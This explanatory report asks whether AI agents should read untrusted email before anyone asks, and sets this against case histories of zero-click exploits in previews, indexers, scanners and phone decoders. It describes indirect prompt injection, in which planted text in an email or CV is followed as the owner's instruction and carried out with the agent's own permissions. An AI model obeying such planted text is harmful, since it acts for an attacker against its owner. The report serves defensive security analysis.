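# Should AI agents read untrusted content before anyone asks?

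## What it means for software to read content before anyone asks

Automatic ingestion means that a program processes content before anyone asks it to. Most of it goes unnoticed. A mail server inspects a message before delivering it, a phone creates a preview of a video that has just arrived, and a file manager makes a thumbnail for each item in a folder. Much of this material is untrusted content, meaning anything a stranger can put in front of a program, such as an email, invitation, attachment or web page. Attackers have exploited such processing for more than twenty years because they don't have to persuade a victim to open anything.

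AI agents now do much the same. An assistant with access to a mailbox may read each new message, summarise it and sometimes answer it while the user is busy elsewhere. Engineers made the older programs safer in three ways. They ran the risky code in a restricted environment, delayed processing until somebody opened the item, or rebuilt the file from its permitted parts and discarded the original. Whether agents bring back the old exposure, and whether the old defences help, depends first on what happens to content between when it arrives and when the user looks at it.

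### The path of one email

Suppose a stranger emails an office worker at three in the morning, while the worker is asleep. The worker's employer uses Microsoft 365, Microsoft's hosted mail and office service. The email offers a quotation for office removals that nobody requested, in an attached Word document.

The mail server is the first software to read a message. According to Microsoft, its service starts by checking the sender's reputation, and rejects most spam at that stage. It then scans the message for malware, and then checks it against any rules the employer has set up, such as one that notifies a manager about certain messages. To do any of this, the server has to work out where the headers end, where the body begins and which bytes belong to the attachment. A parser is code that turns the bytes of a file or message into a structure a program can use, and many of the older security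 problems start in parsers.

Employers can pay for an extra layer called Safe Attachments, which also opens the document in a virtual environment before delivery. Microsoft calls this detonation, and it typically takes no more than 15 minutes. So a machine the owner has never heard of opens the stranger's document before the owner has done anything.

When a copy of the document is saved to the owner's PC, a virus scanner scans it. A modern Word file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, so the scanner has to unpack it and parse the contents, and it must be able to parse every other format a stranger might send. Microsoft explains that Defender Antivirus, the scanner built into Windows, needs high privileges to inspect the whole system, and that researchers inside and outside the company had found flaws in its content parsers that could let an attacker run code. Stevens (2018) argues in *Windows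 Defender's Sandbox* that so much parsing code probably contains many bugs, and that an exploitable bug is far worse in a process with high privileges.

Since October 2018 Defender has been able to run its riskiest work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term more strictly, as an environment where software can access only the system resources it is authorised to use. Defender splits its scanner into one process that keeps full privileges and a much weaker one that scans the untrusted input and unpacks archives, still without the owner doing anything.

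The owner may want to find that quotation again, so a search indexer has to record which words are in it before anyone searches. Microsoft's *File formats indexed by Exchange Search*, a list from the time of the 2013 mail server, gives an idea of how much code this takes. The default filters covered Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Publisher, Visio, OneNote, PDF, web pages, calendar entries, contact cards, ZIP archives, and GIF and JPEG images. Filters for MP3, AVI and PNG files were off by default.

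At nine the owner sits down and clicks on the message in the list, perhaps only to delete it. This is the first step a person has taken, and the owner has not yet decided whether to trust the message. Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Office* explains that selecting a message in Outlook 2003 was already enough to display it, and that Outlook 2007 extended the same pane to attachments. Code called a preview handler draws the attachment. According to Microsoft's *Preview Handlers*, it produces a read-only view when someone selects the file, without starting Word, and by default it runs in a separate process with low privileges.

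An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act (send, delete, book, pay) as well as answer. NIST (2025) describes the mechanism as a loop in which software prompts a model, processes the output, for example by calling a function that the output selects, and puts the result into the next prompt. People have begun to run such loops on their mail. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, reports on agents that read every message, decide which ones to ignore, draft some replies for approval, send others on their own, and arrange or decline meetings. If the owner had an agent like that, it would have run the quotation through a language model, and perhaps answered it, six hours before the owner sat down, based only on a general instruction about mail that the owner had given weeks earlier.

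At this last stop, a converter first extracts the text from the Word document, which is parsing again, with the usual risks. The text then goes into the model's prompt next to the owner's instructions. The meaning of the words made no difference to the scanner, the indexer or the preview handler, but it can change what the model does. If the text contains instructions, the model may follow them as if the owner had given them, so an agent adds a new risk to those of parsing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this.

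A system's attack surface is all the code and behaviour that an outsider's input can reach. NIST's glossary defines it as the points on the system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. Each convenience feature that handles the email enlarges it. Project Zero (2026), a team of security researchers at Google, built an exploit chain for the Pixel 9 phone that used the automatic transcription of incoming audio. The team warned that AI features could greatly enlarge the part of a phone's attack surface that attackers can reach without the user clicking anything.

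A zero-click attack requires no action by the victim. Attacks on the mail server, the scanner or the indexer fit that definition. An attack on the preview pane does not quite fit, because someone has to select the item. Researchers and vendors use the term more loosely for AI assistants, often including attacks that take effect only when the owner asks the assistant a question, so readers also need to know what triggers the attack.

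### Four triggers

A trigger is the event that causes the reading. Four kinds matter for agents.

1. Arrival. The message comes in and the software processes it at once, as a spam filter does.
2. A standing instruction or schedule. The owner has told the agent to deal with new mail, or to prepare a summary every morning, and the agent reads whatever is there when the time comes.
3. An unrelated question that pulls the item in. The owner asks about something else, and the assistant fetches the stranger's email as background.
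4. A direct request. The owner points to this email and asks for a summary or a reply.

The unrelated question is the least obvious of these cases. An assistant usually can't fit a whole mailbox into a prompt, so when the owner asks what the office move will cost, a retrieval system searches the mail for passages that look relevant and copies the best matches into the prompt beside the question. NIST describes such context as "query-dependent", meaning the question determines what goes in. A stranger's emailed quotation for office removals is a fairly good match, though the owner didn't ask about that email and may not know it exists. Automatic ingestion means reading content before anyone has asked for that particular content, so it includes this case, arrival and the standing instruction, but not the direct request.

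Greshake and colleagues made some of these distinctions in 2023, separating content that an attacker sends, such as an email that a spam filter or an assistant will process, from content that sits on a website or in a document until a search retrieves it. They also described a browser sidebar that could summarise whatever page the user had open, a case close to a direct request.

These categories overlap. To an attacker, an agent that checks the inbox every five minutes is nearly the same as one that starts whenever a message arrives, and always-on agent products blur the distinction further. The two differ in the owner's control, because the owner gives a standing instruction and can withdraw it, whereas a vendor or an employer's administrator usually chooses processing on arrival. Selecting a message in a preview pane doesn't fit any category well. It is closest to a direct request, though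 someone who clicks on a message to delete it hardly means to request anything.

The trigger mostly determines how far an attacker can count on the content being read. If the software reads content as soon as it arrives, the attacker can choose when that happens. If it reads the content only in response to an unrelated question, the attack may be delayed for months or never happen. An owner who directly asks the software to read a message has at least had the chance to see the sender's name and the subject line, for whatever protection that gives.

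### Two ways for content to do harm

In the older kind of attack, called memory corruption, crafted input overwrites a program's memory and sometimes takes control of the program. For example, a parser sets aside memory for a picture inside the Word document. If a faulty parser copies in more data than that space can hold, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the values that determine what the processor does next. The program then does things its programmers never wrote, with whatever privileges it has, which is why a scanner with full control of a PC is an attractive target. The attack depends on a mistake in a particular piece of code, so the same file no longer works as an attack once the programmers correct that mistake.

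The model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's instructions and the removal firm's email as one long text. In a prompt injection, the model follows a passage in the email as an instruction, and the agent carries it out with permissions it legitimately holds, such as permission to send mail. No process crashes, and an administrator who checked the records afterwards would find an authorised program using an authorised function.

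David C explains why this is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant writes an instruction to the model into their CV. In conventional computing, the machine processes data and instructions differently, so an engineer can enforce the border between them. Some processors, for instance, tag memory by purpose, which helps protect against the overflows described above. A language model has no such border. It takes the text so far and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of who wrote the text.

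NIST had compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to look for a similar fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing database queries so that input never counts as a command, but prompt injection may never have such a remedy. Still, both sources attribute the flaw to the mixing of data with instructions, and NIST concedes that current mitigations don't protect fully. The post suggests thinking of the model instead as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes a language model as "inherently confusable".

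That seems right as an account of the mechanism: the model has no firm internal border between instructions and data. But we can't infer from this how often a given model will treat data as instructions. Developers train models to rank their users' instructions above anything in the data, and they mark outside text as data in the prompt. We need measurements to know how well these methods work.

The difference between the two kinds of harm determines which of the old defences still work, because each defence is built on an assumption about where the harm occurs. A sandbox works well when a program needs little access to do its job. A virus scanner's parser can run without the network or the owner's files, but an agent needs the owner's mail and calendar to be useful, and the attacker wants only the access it already has. Deferred rendering, which leaves content unprocessed until a person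 chooses to open it, protects the owner while the item stays unopened. Much junk mail is never opened, but if the owner asks about the email, the model will read the same text a few hours later.

Content disarm and reconstruction software takes a file apart, keeps only the permitted elements and builds a clean copy from them. This works only if the software can tell dangerous elements from wanted ones by their type. In a prompt injection, the dangerous element can be ordinary text, the same type as wanted content such as a quotation. The defences might still work if an engineer changed the sandbox's boundaries or allowed far less than a whole paragraph of prose through the rebuilding step. But their good record against broken parsers is weak evidence that they would protect a model that is working as designed.

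### Whether to read, and when

People who argue about agents and email often treat two questions as one: whether an agent should read untrusted content at all, and whether it should do so before anyone asks. If an owner keeps the agent away from new mail but then asks it to summarise a removal firm's quotation, the model still reads a stranger's words. Waiting for a request may reduce the number of such emails the model reads, but it doesn't change what the model does with the ones it reads.

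An agent can also read everything before anyone asks and have little power to act on it. *Agentic Email* repeats the programmer Simon Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta", his name for systems that combine untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. The essay then describes one person's workaround, an agent that can read mail but not change it, has no internet connection, and writes its drafts to a plain text file for a human to review. This agent still reads the mail just as early, but it lacks the third element, outside communication. According to the essay, such an agent is far less capable, and some risk remains.

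David C passes on a more general rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The removal firm has no right to send mail from the owner's account, so a model shouldn't be able to do so while it reads the firm's email. The rule would apply whether or not the owner had asked about the email.

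Timing also affects who can try to attack the agent. If it reads messages on arrival, anyone whose mail gets past the spam filter can try, and an attacker who fails can send a different version the next day. Making the agent wait limits this to senders whose messages the owner picks out. The benefit depends on the owner's habits, since someone who asks every morning for a summary of everything new gains almost nothing from the wait.

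## Case reports of attacks through previews, thumbnails and background scanners

Recorded attacks on software that reads content before its user does go back to at least 1999. The evidence comes mostly from security advisories, in which a vendor or response team describes a flaw and its fix, and from write-ups by the researchers who found the flaws. The eight cases here all concern desktop computers and servers, but phones that decode messages on arrival have been attacked too.

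| Case | What processed the content | The least that had to happen | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleBoy, 1999 | Mail preview | Someone selects the message | No direct reports by June 2000 |
| Nimda, 2001 | Mail and file previews | Someone selects the message or file | Yes |
| Windows Metafile, 2005–06 | Thumbnails, search index | A file lands in an indexed folder | Yes, though the reports about indexing come from test machines |
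| Shortcut icon, 2010 | File manager | Someone opens the folder | Yes |
| Linux media files, 2016 | Search index, thumbnails | Someone visits a web page | None; a researcher's demonstration |
| Symantec engine, 2016 | Virus scanner | An email arrives | None; a researcher's disclosure |
| Microsoft engine, 2017 | Virus scanner | An email arrives | None known at the time of the fix |
| Outlook reminder, 2023 | Reminder sound | A message arrives or its reminder comes up | Yes |

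### Mail previews and a reminder

The Melissa email virus of March 1999 did nothing until someone double-clicked the attachment, and CBS News reported that many people avoided trouble by deleting the message unread. That habit was less help against BubbleBoy, a worm that the antivirus company Network Associates reported in November. Singapore's National Computer Board warned that BubbleBoy had no attachment and worked from the message itself. According to *"BubbleBoy" Virus Reported* (Bekker, 1999), the worm ran in Microsoft Outlook when the user opened the message, but in Outlook Express it ran even if the message only appeared in the preview pane, so clicking on the message to delete it could be enough to run the worm. F-Secure's antivirus catalogue entry, *Bubbleboy*, describes it as the first worm able to spread by email without anyone opening an attachment.

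Both mail programs used Internet Explorer to display formatted messages, which could contain scripts. CERT/CC's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000), a note from Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency team, traces BubbleBoy to a component that could create and change files on the disk. Microsoft had wrongly labelled the component safe for scripts, so a script in an email could use it without the user's approval. The component was made for software developers, and very few people probably needed it when reading their mail.

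So BubbleBoy depended on a wrong label and involved no memory corruption. Microsoft (1999) had released a patch on 31 August, ten weeks before news of the worm. The patch removed the label, and Internet Explorer then asked the user first. As of June 2000, CERT/CC had received no direct report of a BubbleBoy infection, but new infections by kak, another worm that used the same flaw, were still being reported nine months after the patch.

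Nimda, which CERT/CC (2001) described on 18 September 2001, also got in through Internet Explorer's handling of mail. The browser used a label stating an attachment's type to determine how to open it, and for a few unusual types it mistakenly ran the attachment. Opening or previewing the message could infect a PC running any version of Windows from 95 to 2000. The worm also left copies of itself in shared folders, where a colleague could run one by selecting it in Windows Explorer, the file manager, with the preview option on. Microsoft had corrected the browser's table of types on 29 March, nearly six months earlier. In the accompanying bulletin, Microsoft (2001) told customers that an attacker would have to persuade them to visit a website or open the email. CERT/CC later passed on reports that previewing the email was enough.

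But Nimda also broke into web servers through unrelated flaws and spread to people who browsed the infected sites, so we can learn little about previews from its overall reach.

CVE-2023-23397, a flaw in Outlook for Windows, required less of the victim than either worm. An Outlook item can specify a sound file for its reminder, and Outlook accepted a file location on an outside server. When Outlook tried to fetch the sound, it began a login that the attacker could relay to other systems. Microsoft (2023) stated that this needed no action by the user. Two accounts differ on when the attack happens, but in both it can happen before the user looks at the message. WA SOC's *Microsoft Outlook Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, states that it happens when Outlook retrieves and processes the message, possibly before the preview pane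 shows it. Trend Micro, a security company, states that it happens when the reminder appears.

Attackers knew about this flaw before Microsoft did. After a report from CERT-UA, Ukraine's response team, Microsoft concluded that a Russia-based group had used it against a limited number of government, transport, energy and military organisations in Europe. The flaw affected every supported version of Outlook for Windows, but not the phone, Mac or web versions. Microsoft's update made Outlook ignore the sound file unless it came from the local machine or a trusted network, and its updated mail servers removed the setting from messages. In May 2023 Microsoft also had to patch Windows, because the internet company Akamai had found a way round the fix.

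This case resembles a prompt injection more than the other older cases do. The attack corrupted no memory. It made Outlook use a normal feature and the owner's real credentials on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft could still fix it with a rule, because software can check whether a file location is inside a trusted network, whereas no comparable check exists for a sentence in an email. The first version of Microsoft's check had a flaw.

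### Pictures, icons and search indexes

Windows Metafile is an old picture format that stores an image as drawing commands, which Windows executes to display it. CERT/CC's *Microsoft Windows Metafile handler SETABORTPROC GDI Escape vulnerability* (2005) reports that one obsolete command let a picture run code of the attacker's choice. Microsoft had kept that command only for compatibility with 16-bit versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution* records that the company learned of attacks on customers on 27 December 2005, before a patch existed.

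The next day, Mikko (2005), in *Be careful with WMF files*, reported that a test machine at F-Secure had become infected after someone downloaded one of the malicious pictures with a command-line tool. The tool only saved the file, but the machine also had Google Desktop, a search program that indexed new files in real time. Google Desktop called the flawed Windows component to extract the picture's details for its index.

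*Desktop Search and the WMF vulnerability* (Brandon, 2006) describes a test of Microsoft's rival product, Windows Desktop Search, in which a member of its development team tried a malicious picture in a virtual machine. The indexer triggered the flaw when the tester saved the picture in an indexed folder, but not when the picture came as an Outlook attachment with attachment indexing turned on. The team had built a separate process for mail attachments, reasoning that a malicious one would "probably be indexed long before you read the e-mail".

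An interested party ran this test with only one sample file, and Brandon doesn't explain what the separate process did differently. Still, it is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison, because the file and the indexer stayed the same and only the handling changed. Brandon adds that just browsing to the folder also appeared to cause infection, because Windows Explorer loads thumbnails and file properties.

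Microsoft (2006) released the fix for Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 on 5 January, removing support for the obsolete command in metafiles. Eight days after F-Secure had published its account of the indexer, Microsoft told customers in the bulletin that nothing malicious could happen unless a user was logged on and reading email or visiting websites.

A shortcut is a small file that points to a program or document, and Windows Explorer draws its icon as soon as someone opens the folder containing it. In 2010, drawing the icon was enough to run an attacker's code with the rights of the logged-on user, on every supported version of Windows. The shortcut could arrive on a USB stick, a network share or a website. Microsoft (2010) warned customers on 16 July and released an update on 2 August that checked the icon reference properly. By then several families of malware were using the flaw. The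 best known was Stuxnet, which attackers used against Iran's nuclear programme. Paganini (2015), in *Microsoft tries to fix again LNK flaw exploited by Stuxnet*, reports that the repair was incomplete and that Microsoft had to redo it in March 2015.

Until the update was ready, customers could protect themselves by turning off shortcut icons, which made most shortcuts look like the same blank white square. Microsoft conceded that this "does impact usability". Old flaws of this kind also remain on machines that nobody updates. GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2010-2568* includes a September 2022 entry from the US government's list of exploited flaws, with a deadline of 6 October that year for applying the updates.

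### Indexers and thumbnailers on Linux

In late 2016 the security researcher Chris Evans showed how three convenient defaults on Linux combined so that visiting a web page could put a stranger's file through a media parser with no further action by the user. Google's Chrome browser saved downloads without asking, and a web page could start a download by itself. On desktops that use the GNOME environment, a program called Tracker then indexed every new file. It used GStreamer, a media library meant to play almost anything, for audio and video.

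Böck (2016), in *GStreamer and the state of Linux desktop security*, lists the formats in which Evans found bugs: music from Nintendo games, a screen-recording format from VMware, and animations from a DOS program last released 21 years earlier. Standard GNOME installations on Fedora and Debian, two widely used versions of Linux, could read the last two. Evans complained that a serious memory corruption flaw had taken only a few minutes to find. A later exploit used Super Nintendo music files, which GStreamer plays by emulating the console's processors. SecurityWeek's *0-Day Exploits Could Wreak Havoc on Linux Desktops* reported that it worked on Fedora 25 with Chrome and on Ubuntu 16.04. According to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Best Client-Side Bug* (2017), the flaws also allowed reliable attacks on Ubuntu's video thumbnailer.

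These were demonstrations, and Böck notes that malware for Linux desktops practically doesn't exist, perhaps because too few people use them to interest criminals. But Böck then ran an automated bug-finding tool on GStreamer, probably the first time anyone had tried one on it, and quickly found several more flaws, which its developers soon fixed. A GNOME developer had meanwhile posted a preliminary patch to put Tracker's file-reading process in a sandbox. But Carlos Garnacho, in a message that Mueller (2016) quotes on a GNOME mailing list, pointed out that a thumbnailer, a previewer or the browser could encounter the same infected file, and that they needed isolation too.

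### Virus scanners

The scanner cases are the most awkward because the attacker's way in was the program that owners had installed for protection. In June 2016, Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Project Zero, reported several critical flaws in the engine shared by all Symantec and Norton antivirus products, from the home versions to those for company mail servers. The engine intercepted everything the computer read or wrote, so an attacker only had to email a file to the victim, who didn't need to open it or interact with it. A worm could have spread between machines without any user's help.

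One of the flaws was in Symantec's code for unpacking compressed programs. Compression changes what a program looks like, so a scanner has to unpack it before it can recognise anything. The code that handled a few older versions of one commercial compression tool overflowed a block of memory by copying in more data than it could hold. On Windows this code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a successful attacker controls the whole machine. On Linux and the Mac it ran with full administrator rights. Ormandy found another overflow in the code that parsed PowerPoint files.

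Symantec had also built open-source unpacking code into its engine and had not updated it for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known flaws in that code affected its products, and some already had public exploits. Duo Security's *That Big Symantec Antivirus Bug* dates Symantec's advisory to 28 June 2016. Ormandy credits the company with fixing the bugs quickly, though some of its products could not update automatically, so administrators had to act themselves. Project Zero had already written about similar flaws in scanners from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

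On 8 May 2017, Microsoft (2017) announced that it had fixed a memory corruption flaw in its Malware Protection Engine. Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, also of Project Zero, had reported the flaw. The engine was part of Windows Defender, Microsoft's scanners for businesses and its Exchange mail servers. It ran under LocalSystem, a Windows account with control of the entire machine, so an attacker who got in could install programs, delete data or create new accounts. According to Project Zero's report, a copy of which is in the Vulners vulnerability database, the engine did not yet have a sandbox.

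Microsoft and Project Zero disagreed about what would trigger the attack. Microsoft wrote that the engine scans an emailed file when the recipient opens it, while Project Zero wrote that the recipient need not even read the email. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*, an advisory for European Union institutions, uses much of Microsoft's wording but agrees with Project Zero on this point. Project Zero's account is more believable, because Microsoft itself wrote that the engine scans files automatically whenever real-time protection is on.

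Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the advisory, and it rated exploitation as less likely. Its engine normally updated itself within 48 hours, so most owners never had to do anything, an advantage that Symantec partly lacked.

People who never opened attachments from strangers were exposed to the flaws Ormandy found only because they had installed Norton for extra protection. For that reason, Ormandy described installing antivirus software as a significant tradeoff. An AI model that screens incoming mail is similarly exposed, since it has to read the most dangerous messages to keep them from everyone else.

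### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, a convenience feature gave strangers access to software features that hardly anyone used. These included a component for developers, some unusual attachment types, a drawing command from 16-bit Windows, game-console music, an old compression tool and a custom reminder sound. The vendors had kept them because supporting one more format seems to have no downside, and an indexer or scanner that covers everything is more useful than one with gaps. The shortcut flaw is an exception, since every Windows desktop has shortcuts.

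The code also had more privilege than its task required. The clearest case is the scanners, which parsed hostile files with control of the whole machine. Previews and icons ran with the user's rights, which were lower but still far more than a program needs to draw a picture. Böck quotes Evans's argument that an indexer is close to an ideal candidate for a sandbox because it takes in a piece of a file, puts out a few words and perhaps a thumbnail, and so needs hardly any rights. In the Outlook case, no hostile code ran, and the excess privilege was Outlook's ability to start a login with any server named in a message.

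The third regularity is that the people responsible for the code often did not think a stranger could reach it. Symantec's neglected libraries and the apparent lack of modern testing on GStreamer suggest this. So do Microsoft's bulletins of 2001, 2006 and 2017, each of which described an attack as harder to trigger than other people found it to be. Brandon's colleagues are the exception. They assumed that strangers could reach the indexer through the mailbox and built the attachment process accordingly, and it withstood their test.

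Convenience features still give attackers a way in, as automatic audio transcription did in the Pixel 9 exploit chain of 2026.

### The limits of case reports

A case report shows that an attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often it happens. Nobody publishes advisories about the messages that preview panes display safely. To estimate the risk per message or file, we would need to know how many messages Outlook Express previewed in 1999, or how many files Norton scanned in 2016, and how many of them were hostile. The advisories contain neither number. The eight cases are consistent with a risk small enough for an ordinary user to ignore, or with one large enough to justify turning the features off.

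The cases also don't show which features are more dangerous. The scanner flaws look the most severe because they required no action from the victim and gave the attacker control of the whole machine, but neither disclosure mentions any victims. The shortcut flaw required someone to open a folder, yet several groups of attackers used it. Severity in an advisory describes the harm a successful attack could do, which doesn't determine which flaws attackers choose. The most successful attackers may also never appear in the record. The targeted Outlook attacks came to light because CERT-UA investigated them, and a quieter campaign might have gone unreported.

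The case reports also depend on which software researchers choose to examine. Ormandy reported flaws in several antivirus engines, and Evans found bugs in GStreamer in minutes. Their findings show that those parsers were in poor condition, but not whether the parsers nobody examined were better or worse. A year may have many reports only because a good researcher took an interest.

The case reports also omit how many attacks the scanners prevented, so they can't show whether scanning on arrival was a mistake. Symantec's engine presumably stopped a great deal of malware while it had these flaws, and a customer who removed it would have lost that protection. The reports are better evidence for changing how the scanning was done, because the engine could have provided that protection without running a parser in the Windows kernel.

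## Case reports of attacks on phones that decode messages on arrival

Anyone who knows a phone's number can send it a file. The messaging app fetches the picture, video or recording and often starts decoding it before the owner opens the message. Researchers have documented attacks on this decoding since 2015. Most of these attacks used memory corruption flaws in decoders, and in several cases spyware had exploited the flaw before researchers found it. The newest cases involve AI features, because phones now decode some messages early so that those features can process them.

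| Case | Trigger | Exposed software | Fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagefright, 2015 | A multimedia message arrives | Android 2.2 to 5.1 | August 2015 on Google's Nexus phones, later or never on others | None in the disclosures |
| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | An iMessage arrives | iOS before 14.8 | 13 September 2021 | Yes |
| Samsung image flaw, 2024–25 | A scheduled scan of saved pictures, perhaps after a tap to download | Galaxy phones without the April 2025 update | April 2025 | Yes, unnamed |
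| WhatsApp and Apple, 2025 | A WhatsApp message arrives | WhatsApp for iOS before 2.25.21.73, on iOS before 18.6.2 | Apple's part on 20 August 2025 | Probably |
| Pixel 9, 2026 | An audio message arrives | Pixel 9 without the January 2026 update | Early January 2026 | None; a demonstration |
| Pixel 10, 2026 | An audio message arrives | Pixel 10 with the December 2025 update or an older one | January and February 2026 | None; a demonstration |
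| Pegasus in Serbia, 2025–26 | An iMessage arrives | Probably iOS before 18.4.1 | 16 April 2025 | Yes |

### Stagefright and the multimedia message

After the network notifies a phone of a multimedia message, the phone downloads the attachment. In 2015, Android phones commonly did this without asking the user. In eWeek's *Android Stagefright Flaw Puts Hundreds of Millions of Users at Risk* (2015), Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium explained that Android then processed the message automatically with Stagefright, its media playback library.

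Drake had found several memory corruption flaws in that library. According to Avraham, Drake and Bassen (2015), in *Experts Found a Unicorn in the Heart of Android*, an attacker needed only the phone number and could delete the message before the owner saw it, leaving only a notification. They estimated that 950 million devices were exposed, 95% of those running Android. This estimate, from a company that sells phone security, counts phones with the faulty library and does not measure how many were attacked.

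Google (2015) rated the worst of the flaws critical because Stagefright ran inside mediaserver, a service that could access audio and video streams and, on many phones, hardware drivers that ordinary apps could not access. As with the virus scanners, the parser had far more privilege than it needed to play a video.

Google repaired the library and changed two of its messaging apps, Hangouts and Messenger, so that they no longer passed media automatically to vulnerable services. The app changes removed the trigger without fixing the flaw, and they were worth making because the repair was slow to reach phones. Google had put Zimperium's patches into its own code within 48 hours, but each phone maker then had to issue an update, and Avraham and colleagues expected phones more than 18 months old to get none. Neowin's *Google announces monthly security updates for Nexus devices* reported that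 Google announced monthly updates for its own Nexus phones within days of the disclosure.

Some other messaging apps continued to decode multimedia messages automatically. Jurczyk (2020) found that Samsung's default messaging app exposed a fragile, little-known image decoder to incoming messages, and built a zero-click attack that worked on Samsung's latest flagship phones at the time.

### FORCEDENTRY and the step outside the sandbox

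NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus to governments. In 2016 its customers were sending targets text messages with links, which a wary target could decline to click. By 2021 they no longer needed targets to click. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's infected phone and found an exploit that arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, reported that it worked against iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches.

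Apple already had a sandbox for untrusted message content, called BlastDoor, but the attack went through code that ran outside it. According to Beer and Groß (2021), Apple wanted animated GIFs in a chat to loop forever instead of playing once, so iMessage passed any GIF to a separate process that would adjust the loop setting. This happened soon after a message arrived and well before the phone displayed it.

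Beer and Groß suspect that the programmers, who wanted GIFs to loop, meant only to copy the file and edit one field. Instead, the function they called decoded the picture and redrew it, using a library that supported many formats besides GIF. This exposed more than 20 image decoders, probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to messages from strangers. NSO used a flaw in the code that handled a late-1990s compression format for scanned black-and-white documents. The decoding process ran in its own sandbox, but the attackers could escape that too.

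Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 14.8 on 13 September 2021. A week later, iOS 15.0 moved GIF decoding entirely into BlastDoor, and in October, iOS 14.8.1 reduced the number of formats that the process outside BlastDoor could decode. Those later changes also kept attackers from reaching other, undiscovered bugs. But attacks on iMessage continued. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes another zero-click attack by the same company, again through a picture attachment in a slightly obscure compression format.

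### The image exploits disclosed in 2025

Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six suspicious picture files to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. The files' names suggested they had arrived over WhatsApp. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they carried spyware for Samsung phones and named it LANDFALL. It could record through the microphone, track the phone's location and collect photos, contacts and call logs. Its code listed models from the Galaxy S22, S23 and S24 ranges and two folding phones, and the uploads pointed to possible targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco.

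The pictures exploited a flaw in an image library that Samsung installs on its phones. Samsung received a private report of the flaw on 25 September 2024 and fixed it in April 2025. Two of the six files date from January and February 2025, so attackers were apparently still using the flaw months after the report.

Google Project Zero (2025) worked out that the spyware was designed to run inside a Samsung system service that provides "intelligent" or AI-powered features to other Samsung apps. The service periodically scans the pictures and videos stored on the phone, including pictures downloaded by WhatsApp. It therefore decoded these pictures on a schedule, whether or not the owner ever looked at them again.

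But the picture had to get into the store first. WhatsApp is designed not to download pictures from unknown senders automatically, so a target may have had to tap the picture once. Unit 42 describes the attack as possibly zero-click. Google Project Zero would count it as one-click unless the attackers had a way to avoid the tap, and it knows of no evidence that they did. Project Zero's description seems safer. Even so, tapping a picture to see it is hardly agreeing to have an AI service decode it again later.

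Google Project Zero also points out that this single flaw gave the attackers every photo and video in the phone's media store, without a long chain of further exploits. A service that scans everybody's photos has to be able to read them. A tighter sandbox could have kept the attackers away from other parts of the phone, but not from the photos, unless Samsung had separated the decoding from the rest of the service.

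On iPhones, a flaw in WhatsApp itself allowed attacks that didn't require the user to tap anything. WhatsApp (2025) traced it to incomplete checks on who was authorised to send the messages that keep a user's linked devices synchronised. Infosecurity Magazine's *WhatsApp Patches Zero-Day, Zero-Click Flaw* quotes the company's explanation that an unrelated user could make the target's device process content from any web address. That content could then exploit a second flaw, in ImageIO, Apple's library for decoding pictures. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2* (2025) dates the ImageIO fix to 20 August. WhatsApp judged that attackers may have combined the two flaws against specific people.

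SecurityWeek lists a severity score of only 5.4 out of 10 for the WhatsApp flaw. That may be fair for the flaw alone, which only made a phone fetch and process content. The flaw was serious because of what the decoder would then do with that content, which is easy to miss when flaws are scored one at a time.

In August WhatsApp also told Samsung about another flaw in the same image library, and Samsung patched it in September. In November WhatsApp announced that its parent company's researchers had found a further flaw that could make an iPhone or Mac process media from any web address. WhatsApp had seen no sign that anyone had exploited that flaw.

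### Audio transcription on the Pixel 9

Google Messages, a texting app for Android, decodes incoming audio attachments before the owner interacts with the message, so that transcripts of voice messages are ready in time. On the Pixel 9, a second process decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable, though Google Project Zero could not fully establish its purpose.

Phone makers and other security researchers had questioned whether flaws in media decoders were exploitable on a modern Android phone, and whether anyone but the best-funded attackers could still build a zero-click attack. Google Project Zero built the Pixel 9 chain mentioned earlier to find out, and published it in January 2026. Google also makes the Pixel, so commercial rivalry does not explain the team's criticisms of the phone.

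The attack needed two defects. The first was in the Dolby Unified Decoder, a component that plays the Dolby Digital sound formats. An error in a size calculation let an attacker use a crafted recording to overwrite the decoder's memory and take control of the process running it. That process had restricted privileges, but it could use a hardware driver called BigWave. A defect in that driver gave the attacker control of the kernel, and so of the whole phone. Google Project Zero found it remarkable that two defects were enough. On systems that confine their decoders more tightly, attackers typically need to combine more of them.

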